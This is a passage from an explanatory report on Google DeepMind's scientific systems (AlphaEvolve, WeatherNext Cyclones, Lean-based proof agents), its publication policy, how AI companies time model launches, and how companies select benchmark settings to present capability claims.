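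AlphaEvolve then repeatedly picks some of the better programs found so far and has a language model alter them. It runs the altered versions, scores them with the evaluator and keeps the best correct ones in a database. If it kept only the top scorers, the search could get stuck on variations of one mediocre idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. The system can evolve separate populations independently, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. The paper applies AlphaEvolve to code that performs calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it.

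In one early result, AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers, an operation that AI chips perform constantly. Its method works for complex numbers and needs 48 multiplications, compared with 49 for a method that Volker Strassen found in 1969 and 64 for the schoolbook method. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas.

Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own business. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of scientific agents, lists data centre scheduling, chip circuit design and matrix multiplication code among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google reported that the new scheduling rule recovered 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing capacity, and that faster code for one operation cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. At Google's scale, even such small percentages are worth a lot. These improvements reached Google's operations much faster than AlphaFold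 is reaching patients, because Google could test and deploy the code itself.

The method only works when a computer can score the answer, and writing a good evaluator is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to specify. The basic idea is also easy to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The comparison used Google's reported scores, so the two systems may have had very different computing budgets. Even so, the result suggests that the search procedure alone gives Google little lasting advantage.

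### Forecasting tropical cyclones

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a single AI model that predicts both a cyclone's path and its wind speed better than physics-based models do. Forecasters have long had to choose between two kinds of physics-based model. Global models predict the path well because large air currents steer the cyclone, but their grids are too coarse to capture its strongest winds. Regional models have finer grids and predict wind speed better, but do worse on the path.

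The model takes in two snapshots of the world's atmosphere, six hours apart. Each has 84 weather variables at every point of a grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart. The model predicts the next six hours, feeds the prediction back in, and repeats this until the forecast reaches 15 days. It was trained on about 20 terabytes of past weather data and a second dataset of about 10 megabytes that records nearly 5,000 cyclones.

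The cyclone records are lists of positions and wind speeds, whereas the model works with maps, so the researchers turned the lists into maps. They drew each storm as a smooth bump with the height

exp(−g² / 2ℓ²)

where g is the distance from the storm's centre and ℓ is 120 kilometres. Further maps held the storm's wind speed and size. The network learned to predict these along with the weather, and a separate tracking program turned its predicted maps back into storm paths.

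Because small errors in weather data grow quickly, forecasters want a range of possible futures. The researchers trained the model to minimise a score called the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent forecasts of a quantity such as the temperature at one place, y is what happened, and E means the average. The first term penalises forecasts for being far from the truth. The second rewards them for differing from each other, so repeating one overconfident guess doesn't improve the score. To produce different forecasts, the model draws a small set of random numbers at each step and uses them to alter the whole network slightly. Because each alteration affects the entire map, the weather in neighbouring places stays consistent. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) had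 introduced this technique a year earlier.

The team chose the model's design using storms from 2022, then tested it on storms from 2023 to 2025, retraining it for each year only on data from before that year. For 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading global physics model and 335 for GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model. Three days ahead, the new model's wind speed forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of the main US regional model. Alet and colleagues equate each of these gains with about a decade of ordinary progress.

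The US National Hurricane Center began receiving the model's live forecasts in 2025. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with helping the centre warn Jamaica early about Hurricane Melissa, which strengthened very quickly. More independent evidence comes from the *Peer Review File*, in which one of Nature's anonymous referees reports separately testing live forecasts from a version of the model and finding it better than existing models at predicting wind speed and rapid strengthening. The same referee complained of a "general lack of transparency" and, in the second round of review, noted that the code still lacked the model's architecture and weights (its learned parameters). Google released the code and weights when the paper came out.

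Physics-based forecasting is still necessary. WeatherNext starts from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere that a European forecasting centre produces with a conventional model. At longer range, the hurricane centre's usual average of several models also predicts wind speed better than WeatherNext alone. Adding WeatherNext to that average worked best, cutting errors in position by 28 percent and in wind speed by 6 percent. WeatherNext doesn't yet predict a cyclone's rain or storm surge.

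### Proofs in mathematics

DeepMind's recent mathematical systems depend much more on general models than its earlier ones did. AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind described in the journal Science in October 2026, takes a mathematical statement written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A language model writes a proof, Lean reports where the proof fails, and the model tries again. The fuller version runs many attempts at once and selects among them much as AlphaEvolve does. It can also use AlphaProof, an older system DeepMind trained with reinforcement learning on competition-level problems.

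The fuller version solved 9 of the 353 open problems it tried from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years, and the computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem, according to *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). The same version also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. According to The Decoder, mathematicians who worked with it told its developers that even its failed attempts helped them understand a problem.

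*“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026) notes that the simplest version of the system also solved all nine Erdős problems. This version used little more than a commercial language model and Lean, though it needed more computing on the harder problems. The specialised parts therefore reduced the computing needed, but a good general model could solve the problems without them.

At the start of December 2026, agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved a much deeper result, the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture for the prime 5. The conjecture is about number systems in which factorisation is not always unique. An ordinary whole number splits into primes in only one way, but if √−5 counts as a number too, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of those factors splits any further. Adding the square root of a negative whole number to the fractions gives an imaginary quadratic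 field. For each such field K, mathematicians measure how far unique factorisation fails with a finite collection of elements called the class group, Cl(K). When factorisation is unique, the class group contains only the identity, which plays the role of 1 in multiplication.

The 5-torsion, Cl(K)[5], is the set of elements that give the identity when five copies are multiplied together. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted its average size:

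average of |Cl(K)[5]| over all K with |D| < X → 2 as X → ∞

D is the discriminant, a whole number that measures the size of a field. The identity always counts, so every field contributes at least 1. The average would be 2 if, for example, a quarter of the fields had five such elements and the rest had one.

Cohen and Lenstra predicted the same average for every odd prime, but before December, mathematicians had proved it only for 3, in 1971. For 5, they could not even show that the average stays finite. The number of fields grows in proportion to X, while the best bound on the total size of their 5-torsion, proved in 2000, grew slightly faster than X^(5/4).

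新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) names Cogentic and Aletheia2 as the two agent systems that produced the argument in a 261-page number theory paper. The only human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and a visiting researcher at DeepMind. Cogentic also translated the main theorems into Lean, which accepted them without any extra assumptions. A companion paper proves that a positive proportion of quadratic fields, both real and imaginary, have a class group whose size is divisible by 3.

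DeepMind had improved quickly. Earlier in the year, it tested the original Aletheia on 700 open problems, and most of the system's answers were wrong, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. Aletheia's developers built it to withhold answers it could not confirm. They suspected that many mathematicians would trade some problem-solving power for greater accuracy, InfoQ (2026) reports.

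### From open papers to a six-month wait

Google's most influential AI paper came from outside DeepMind. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a design that lets a model relate each word in a passage directly to the others. Because the model can process all the words of a training text at once, engineers can spread the work over thousands of chips. OpenAI built GPT (the T stands for transformer) on this design, as Anthropic did Claude. Google gave its future competitors the basis of their main products, but it also benefited from what others learned by using the design.

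In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made publishing harder, citing seven current and former researchers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine Google releasing the transformer paper under such rules.

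Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, or that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This is more troubling than the six-month delay, which protects trade secrets and then ends, because hiding unflattering results misleads outsiders about how good a company's models are.

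DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Nobody seems to have published a count of its papers before and after the change, so it's unclear whether output fell. The data firm Zeki did measure hiring, and found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa dropped from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. But rivals were expanding and offering very high pay in the same years, and the data can't separate these causes.

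DeepMind seems to share less about systems with more commercial value. It gave away the cyclone model completely, and it released AlphaFold 3's weights for academic use only. It has published papers about AlphaEvolve but not the system itself. For Gemini, it discloses test results and safety findings, but not the parameter count or training details.

OpenAI and Anthropic are similarly secretive about their main models. OpenAI stopped disclosing the size and training methods of its leading models when it released GPT-4 in 2023, though it has since released some smaller models that anyone can run. Anthropic has published much research on how its models work internally and how they misbehave, but it keeps Claude's weights private. Google's output is broader, mainly because neither rival has a comparable record in weather forecasting or protein structure prediction.

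The companies have also released proofs in different ways. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The code appeared on a personal website without a conventional paper, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). Computers could check the proof at once, but people could hardly read it. DeepMind instead posted 261 pages of ordinary mathematics on December 2 and 3 and had not released its Lean code by December 5, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*.

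### Did science cost Google its place in coding?

Some observers blamed Google's weakness in coding on Hassabis's preference for other research. The argument is plausible because chips and good researchers are scarce, and any that Google devotes to studying proteins are unavailable for improving Gemini's coding.

But the scientific systems use so little computing power that giving up this work would have freed almost no capacity for Gemini. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 TPU cores. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, that comes to less than 10^22 operations, thousands of times fewer than Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. WeatherNext produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a TPU.

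The timing doesn't fit well either. One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said that in the summer of 2025 Google was neglecting coding in favour of search and chat. By then, many of AlphaFold's researchers had already moved to other work.

The argument is stronger for people. Early in 2026 Google moved John Jumper and Jonas Adler, two of AlphaFold's leading researchers, to Code Strike, an internal group trying to improve Gemini's coding. Google evidently thought they could help, so moving them a year earlier might have helped more. Hassabis's own attention and the cost of larger projects such as world models may also have mattered. Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips among projects, so outsiders can't settle that part of the dispute.

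Others see science as the laboratory's distinctive strength. That is clearly true of weather, where government forecasters already use its model. It was also true of protein structure, but independent groups now build on AlphaFold. Anthropic has hired some of AlphaFold's creators and launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery. In mathematics, DeepMind is one of several strong competitors. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, two months before Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

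Scientific success has also earned Google little money directly, and Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away reportedly caused friction inside the company for that reason. Scientific success may still help with recruitment. Zeki found that over the past year DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science, while language model specialists made up 19.2 percent of departures and 15.6 percent of hires.

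The trade-off between science and coding is also weakening. AlphaEvolve works by rewriting programs, and the mathematical agents write proofs in a programming language, so a model that codes better should make both more capable. Google's neglect of coding probably harmed its scientific research more than that research held back its coding.

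## How the companies time and announce new models

Google's weakness in coding became widely known in the summer of 2026 because Pichai had promised a new flagship model for June and Google couldn't deliver it. Companies can avoid missing release dates by waiting to announce a model until it is ready, but frontier laboratories often promote models before customers can use them, sometimes months ahead, because an early promise can stop people from leaving.

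### The stages of a launch

The companies usually hint at a new model before they announce it. Goldman (2025) reports in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that weeks of vague posts and winking emojis on social media preceded the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025. The model card, a document in which a company describes a model and lists its test results, leaked early on the day of release.

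Gemini 4 Argon, a later flagship, went through the remaining stages in two weeks. Google preannounced it on September 30, 2026, before most people could buy or use it. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described the model as "rolling out soon". The announcement included test scores and prices but no release date, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Only a small group of testers had access, mainly for work on cyber defence. A limited preview lets a company look for faults and dangerous uses before millions of people get access, and it needs far fewer chips than a full launch.

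Google followed with a general release on October 13. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in a second post, called *Gemini 4 Argon*, that the model was open to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers". In the Gemini app, only subscribers to the paid Pro and Ultra plans got access, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Google had planned to start with Ultra, the most expensive plan.

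Rivals respond to a new model by releasing one of their own, cutting prices or making a joke. A frontier model takes more than two weeks to build, so a rival that releases one sooner than that must have nearly finished it already.

Companies can skip release stages, and they use the labels loosely. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* announced Gemini 3 Pro "in preview", but the model was available across Google's products the same day.

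### Why companies promise models early

Consider a business that could switch to a rival's model today. Suppose the rival's model would save it g dollars a month, moving would cost s dollars, and its current supplier promises an equally good model in t months. Switching only pays if

g × t > s

If g is $10,000 and s is $25,000, the business should leave only if it expects to wait more than two and a half months. It would stay if promised a new model "next month", as Pichai did in May 2026. Google's next flagship took almost five months, by which time waiting would have cost the business about $48,000. It would have left in May if it had known. Repeatedly delaying a release by a month can therefore keep a customer longer than an honest forecast would, but once customers start expecting delays, even true promises lose much of their effect.

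In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that preannouncements matter more for products that become more useful as more people adopt them. If enough buyers wait for the new product, it starts with a large group of users and the existing one gains fewer. This can happen even when users as a whole would have been better off with the existing product. Language models have this property only weakly, since one person's use of Gemini doesn't make it much better for another.

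Vaporware is software that is announced but arrives very late or never. Microsoft, for example, announced Windows in November 1983 and shipped it two years later. Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied software announcements in *Truth or Consequences* (2001) and concluded that some companies used vaporware deliberately to discourage rivals from developing similar products. That motive probably matters little among frontier AI laboratories, because Google's promise of a better Gemini wouldn't stop OpenAI from training GPT.

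Announcing a product early can also hurt sales of the current one. The usual example is Osborne Computer, which went bankrupt in 1983 after announcing its next machine while dealers still had the old one in stock. Historians disagree about how much the announcement contributed. AI companies are better protected because most customers pay by the month or by the token and can switch to a new model without making another purchase.

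How well the promise of a new model keeps customers from leaving depends on how hard it is to switch, which varies a lot. A programmer who reaches several models through the same tool can switch in minutes, while a large company may have to repeat its security checks and rebuild its software. TechRadar's *‘I also want to feel the frontier’* found in September 2026 that Gemini's fans could easily try another model but didn't want to give up Gemini's links with Android and Google's other products.

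Staff and investors are also deciding whether to stay. A researcher with an offer from a rival has more reason to turn it down if their current employer's next model looks promising. Shareholders want to know what Google is getting for its spending on data centres, and a model in training is one of the few things Google can show them before the revenue arrives.

### The first code red and the launch of Bard

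OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times article *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023) that some OpenAI executives feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. The company told staff to update an older model, and ChatGPT was ready thirteen days later.

About three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was moving teams onto new AI products. Pichai later said on the Times podcast Hard Fork that he hadn't issued a code red, though others at Google might have used the phrase. Google already had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely, partly because wrong answers could do more damage to Google's reputation than to a start-up's.

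Google's first public answer to ChatGPT, Bard, ran on a version of LaMDA. Pichai announced it on February 6, 2023, opened it to a group of testers, and promised wider access in the coming weeks. The next day, Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model, and let some people try it immediately. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

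On February 8, 2023, Reuters pointed out that Google's advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. Google opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on March 21, as promised. For the six weeks before that, most people couldn't try Bard and had little to judge it by except the advertisement.

### Two same-week launches in 2024

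On February 15, 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in up to a million tokens at once. A few hours later OpenAI showed Sora, which made realistic videos from written descriptions and got most of the attention. Both were limited previews. Google opened its model much more widely in April, while OpenAI didn't release Sora to the public until December.

On May 13, one day before Google's annual developer conference, I/O, OpenAI presented GPT-4o. The model could hold a spoken conversation with almost no lag, and Google showed a prototype assistant with similar abilities the next day. OpenAI released GPT-4o's text abilities immediately and promised the new voice feature in the following weeks. In June it postponed the first small test by a month, and most paying users did not get the feature until September. Google's rivals also miss dates. This delay did OpenAI little lasting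 harm, perhaps because customers could already use the rest of the model.

### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

By November 2025 Google was much more confident about launches. It added Gemini 3 to its search engine on the day of release, November 18, the first time it had done so with a new Gemini model. Goldman noted that OpenAI had failed to draw attention away from Google's launch this time. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 the week before, but as a modest update. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24.

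In early December, Altman declared a "code red" of his own. According to press reports of his memo, OpenAI would delay work on shopping and health agents, a personal assistant called Pulse, and advertising so that more employees could improve ChatGPT. Nolan attributes the alarm to Gemini 3's test results and the rapid growth in Gemini's users.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Verge had reported that the company brought the date forward because of Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for releasing it that week. Both accounts could be partly right. GPT-5.2 must have been well advanced when Gemini 3 appeared, so the code red could have changed the date only by days or weeks. Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's business less than feared. He also said the company would probably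 have a code red once or twice a year, so it had evidently become a fairly ordinary way of setting priorities.

### Gemini 3.5 Pro: promised for June

Google did not keep its lead. By April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were gaining business customers, while Google had formed a new coding team and was trying to combine its separate coding tools, according to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026). Google's leaders therefore knew about the coding problem before they promised the model meant to address it.

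Google made that promise at I/O on May 19, when it released Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was already in use inside Google and "will be coming next month". Even that was somewhat disappointing, because many people had expected Pro at the conference, according to PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals*.

Google did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. IT之家's *消息称谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro发布时间推迟至7月，旨在优化模型性能* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says Google moved its target to July to collect more feedback from early testers, some of whom were already using the model. It says Google was also responding to complaints that 3.5 Flash used up tokens too quickly.

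Bloomberg reported in mid-July that Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results. Li infers in *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* that development went through some kind of reset after I/O. Babu reported that Google told Reuters it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners and was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". Google didn't say whether those talks were delaying the release.

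Nolan counts three missed deadlines but names only two, June and mid-July. Of these, Pichai had publicly promised only June. The July target came from unnamed sources, so missing it is better evidence about Google's internal planning than about its honesty with customers.

Bloomberg's sources also blamed the way Google works for the delay. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* lists layers of decision-makers and overlapping coding projects at DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams. According to Li, former employees said some engineers had resisted AI coding because they thought people should write all the important code.

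Flash's continued improvement also made 3.5 Pro harder to justify. Pichai had said in May that 3.5 Flash already beat the previous flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on almost every test. A new Pro model had to be clearly better than Flash to be worth its higher running cost. Google discarded several candidates that weren't, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). The Journal's sources also said that Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can test different ideas at once.

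| Date in 2026 | What Google released | What it said about the next flagship |
|---|---|---|
| May 19 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.5 Pro is coming "next month" |
| July 21 | 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and a cybersecurity version of Flash | 3.5 Pro will launch "as soon as it's ready"; Gemini 4 is in training |
| mid-August | 3.7 Flash | 3.5 Pro is in testing |
| September 2 | 3.8 Flash | 3.5 Pro is "coming soon" |
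| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon, for selected testers | Argon is "rolling out soon" |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon, general release | |

Google began promoting Gemini 4 before it had delivered 3.5 Pro. When it released 3.6 Flash in July, it described Gemini 4 as its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). On an earnings call the next day, analysts asked Pichai whether Gemini could keep up. According to Sophia and Cai's *Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, he admitted that Google needed to improve in coding, talked mostly about Flash, and said people would be pleased with Gemini 4. He was asking investors to overlook a late product because of another that Google hadn't finished. Vaporware often starts this way, but Google delivered within three months.

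Pichai also promised on the call that Google would release models "almost at a monthly cadence". 9to5Google took this to mean Flash models, while Sophia and Cai took it to mean Gemini 4. Google has kept the promise on either reading, releasing Flash models in August and September and Gemini 4 models in October and November.

### What the delay cost

The clearest damage was to Google's reputation. In the week that 3.8 Flash came out, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, celebrated Meta's new model by posting "gemini who?" on X. Morale also suffered, although it's hard to separate cause from effect. Nolan's sources said that being behind had lowered morale, while Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) cites half a dozen current and former employees who said that poor morale was itself delaying models.

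There is little evidence about customers. In the Google developer forum thread *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, one former subscriber reported getting more done in two months with OpenAI's Codex than in a year of paying for Google's service. A long-time subscriber wanted something better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but had no plans to cancel because the subscription includes other useful products. The second post is consistent with the idea that bundled services do more to keep customers subscribed than the promise of a new model, but these are only two accounts.

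Google's overall figures show no obvious damage. Developers and businesses were sending about 22 billion tokens a minute through its models by the second quarter, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to Shao. Cloud revenue grew 82 percent in the same period and doubled in the next. But sales might have grown faster with a competitive flagship model. Cloud revenue is also a poor measure of Gemini's success, because some of it comes from renting chips to Anthropic.

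Releasing a weak 3.5 Pro on time might have hurt Google more than the delay did. Testers would have ranked it within days, and a flagship barely better than Flash would have confirmed that Google was behind. Google's mistake was probably naming a release month before it had solved a known problem. It was more careful with Argon, which it announced without a date and released thirteen days later.

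### September's launches and Gemini 4

Around the start of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra, while Google released another Flash model. TechRadar reported that Gemini users on Reddit joked that Google would now cancel its next Pro model as uncompetitive and start work on the one after it.

Google appears never to have released 3.5 Pro, but Gemini 4 arrived sooner than many expected. 9to5Google had predicted November or December, based on past launches. *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, published by The Information, reported that Kavukcuoglu told a conference on September 23 that the release was near. *Gemini 4 arrive bien plus tôt que prévu* (Golberg, 2026) reported that the model was by then in post-training, the refinement that follows the main training run, and could come well before the end of the year. Google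 announced Argon a week later.

Google introduced three more Gemini 4 models in November: Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen. On November 10, it opened Carbon to the same four groups of users as Argon (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026), Google intends Carbon for research and complex projects, while Neon can work with spreadsheets, PDFs and images.

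Google DeepMind lists separate announcement and availability posts for both Carbon and Argon. Splitting a launch gives Google time for final testing and gets the model into the news twice. OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagships, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in the same month.

### Deliberate timing and a crowded calendar

Launches that fall close together can look like retaliation, but many would do so by chance. Suppose two rivals each release a notable model once a month, on random days. That makes 24 rival launches a year, and the chance that at least one falls within three days of a given Google launch is

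1 − e^(−24 × 7 / 365) ≈ 0.37

If Google also releases a model every month, four or five of its launches a year should fall close to a rival's by chance. Adding Meta and xAI at the same rate raises the chance for each launch to about 60 percent. Companies also avoid launching on weekends and holidays, which pushes launches closer together.

Same-day launches are rarer, at about 6 percent in the two-rival case, but they also happen without any sign of planning. On March 14, 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic released the first Claude, and Google announced access to its PaLM model for developers. Nobody has shown that any of them chose the day because of the others. Nor has anyone shown this for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Sora, which Google and OpenAI announced on the same day in February 2024.

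The evidence of intent is better for May 2024. Google had published the date of I/O two months ahead, whereas OpenAI announced its own event only a few days before. Deepa Seetharaman later reported in the Wall Street Journal, in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024), that OpenAI's executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's conference and draw attention away from it. OpenAI reportedly timed the launch of ChatGPT with rivals in mind too, according to Roose, and whether it did the same with GPT-5.2 is disputed. All three examples involve OpenAI, which may mean that it does this more often or just that its staff talk to reporters more.

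A company can do little to time a launch if its model isn't ready, as happened to Google in June 2026. On June 12 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off for all users until the end of the month. OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 after government requests and released it only in July, Babu reported. Google had already promised a flagship model and had an unusually good opportunity to launch it that month, but 3.5 Pro still wasn't good enough.

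Announcements are much easier to time than releases, because a company can announce a model before it is finished. Schenck noted that Google announced Argon within days of the release of Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers considering either model had a reason to wait for Google's, and the published prices let them compare costs. Nothing public shows that Google chose the date for this reason, and Kavukcuoglu had already said the model was close. Still, rivals' plans probably influence when companies announce models more than when they release them.

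## How capability claims are tested and disputed

Companies release most frontier models with a table of test scores. The models usually did achieve the reported scores, but the company chose the tests, the settings and the rival models, and those choices can determine which model ranks highest. Google published Gemini 4 Argon's scores two weeks before most people could use the model, so at first customers had to take them on trust.

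### How a launch score is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for the company's September 2026 flagship, compares six models on 40 rows of results. Google's entry is Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheaper model, because Google had not yet released its promised flagship. Of the 40 cells for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 32 are blank. OpenAI labels eight of the rows as internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat.

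OpenAI's comparison table includes tests that Astra lost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0 percent. But where a rival's score is blank, readers can't tell whether that rival would have beaten Astra.

The models were allowed to use tools for both of those scores. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported a score of 37.5 percent on the same exam without tools, according to *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (Smith, 2025). The gap between that score and Astra's therefore partly reflects the use of tools.

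Old test questions can also end up in a model's training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent on it. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these flaws before, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 percent on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 percent to 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

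The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose model A always solves 70 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, while model B has an even chance on every task. With one attempt per task, A scores 70 percent and B averages 50. If one success in four attempts is enough, B averages 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 percent, and A still scores 70.

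Something similar happened when Google launched the first Gemini in December 2023. Its headline result was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4. For Gemini, Google had the model write 32 reasoned answers to each question and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. GPT-4's score came from a single answer after five sample questions. Google's technical report gave the results for both methods:

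| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer after five sample questions | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Consensus of 32 reasoned answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 scores higher with the first method, and Gemini scores higher with the second. The launch post compared Gemini's score from the second method with GPT-4's score from the first. This gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points, instead of the 2.7 it had when both models used the second method, and hid its lower score with the first.

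### Reasoning effort and the software around a model

Customers can set how much a frontier model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's launch table gives each model's best score at any effort level. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes the levels separately, in *GPT-6 Astra vs Gemma 4 26B A4B*, and *Claude Fable 5.1*. These are the scores on version 5.0 of its index, which combines nine tests:

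| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 38 |
| Medium | 51 | 43 |
| High | 55 | 47 |
| Extra high | 55 | 50 |
| Maximum | 57 | 49 |

Astra leads at every effort level, but a table comparing Astra at low effort with Fable at high effort would show Fable ahead, 47 to 43. Each company defines its own effort labels, so even matching labels don't guarantee a fair comparison. Cost per task is a better common unit, and Astra's lead grows by that measure. Astra at high effort cost $3.24 per task, less than Fable's $4.47 at low effort, and scored 17 points more.

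Scores also depend on the harness, the software that controls what tools a model can use and what it remembers between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and it gives higher scores for solving them in fewer moves. The organisation behind it ran Astra with two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company and keeps only the notes the model writes. It reached 99.9 percent with the other harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses older history when it gets too long.

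OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI's own products use these settings, so the argument is a good one for anyone deciding what to buy.

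But OpenAI's launch table then set Astra's 99.9 percent beside 7.8 percent for Sol, which matches the low score that had prompted OpenAI's complaint about the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's effect. Similar settings had raised Sol's score to only 38.3 percent on the public games, so most of Astra's gain must come from the model.

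### Arena: votes between anonymous models

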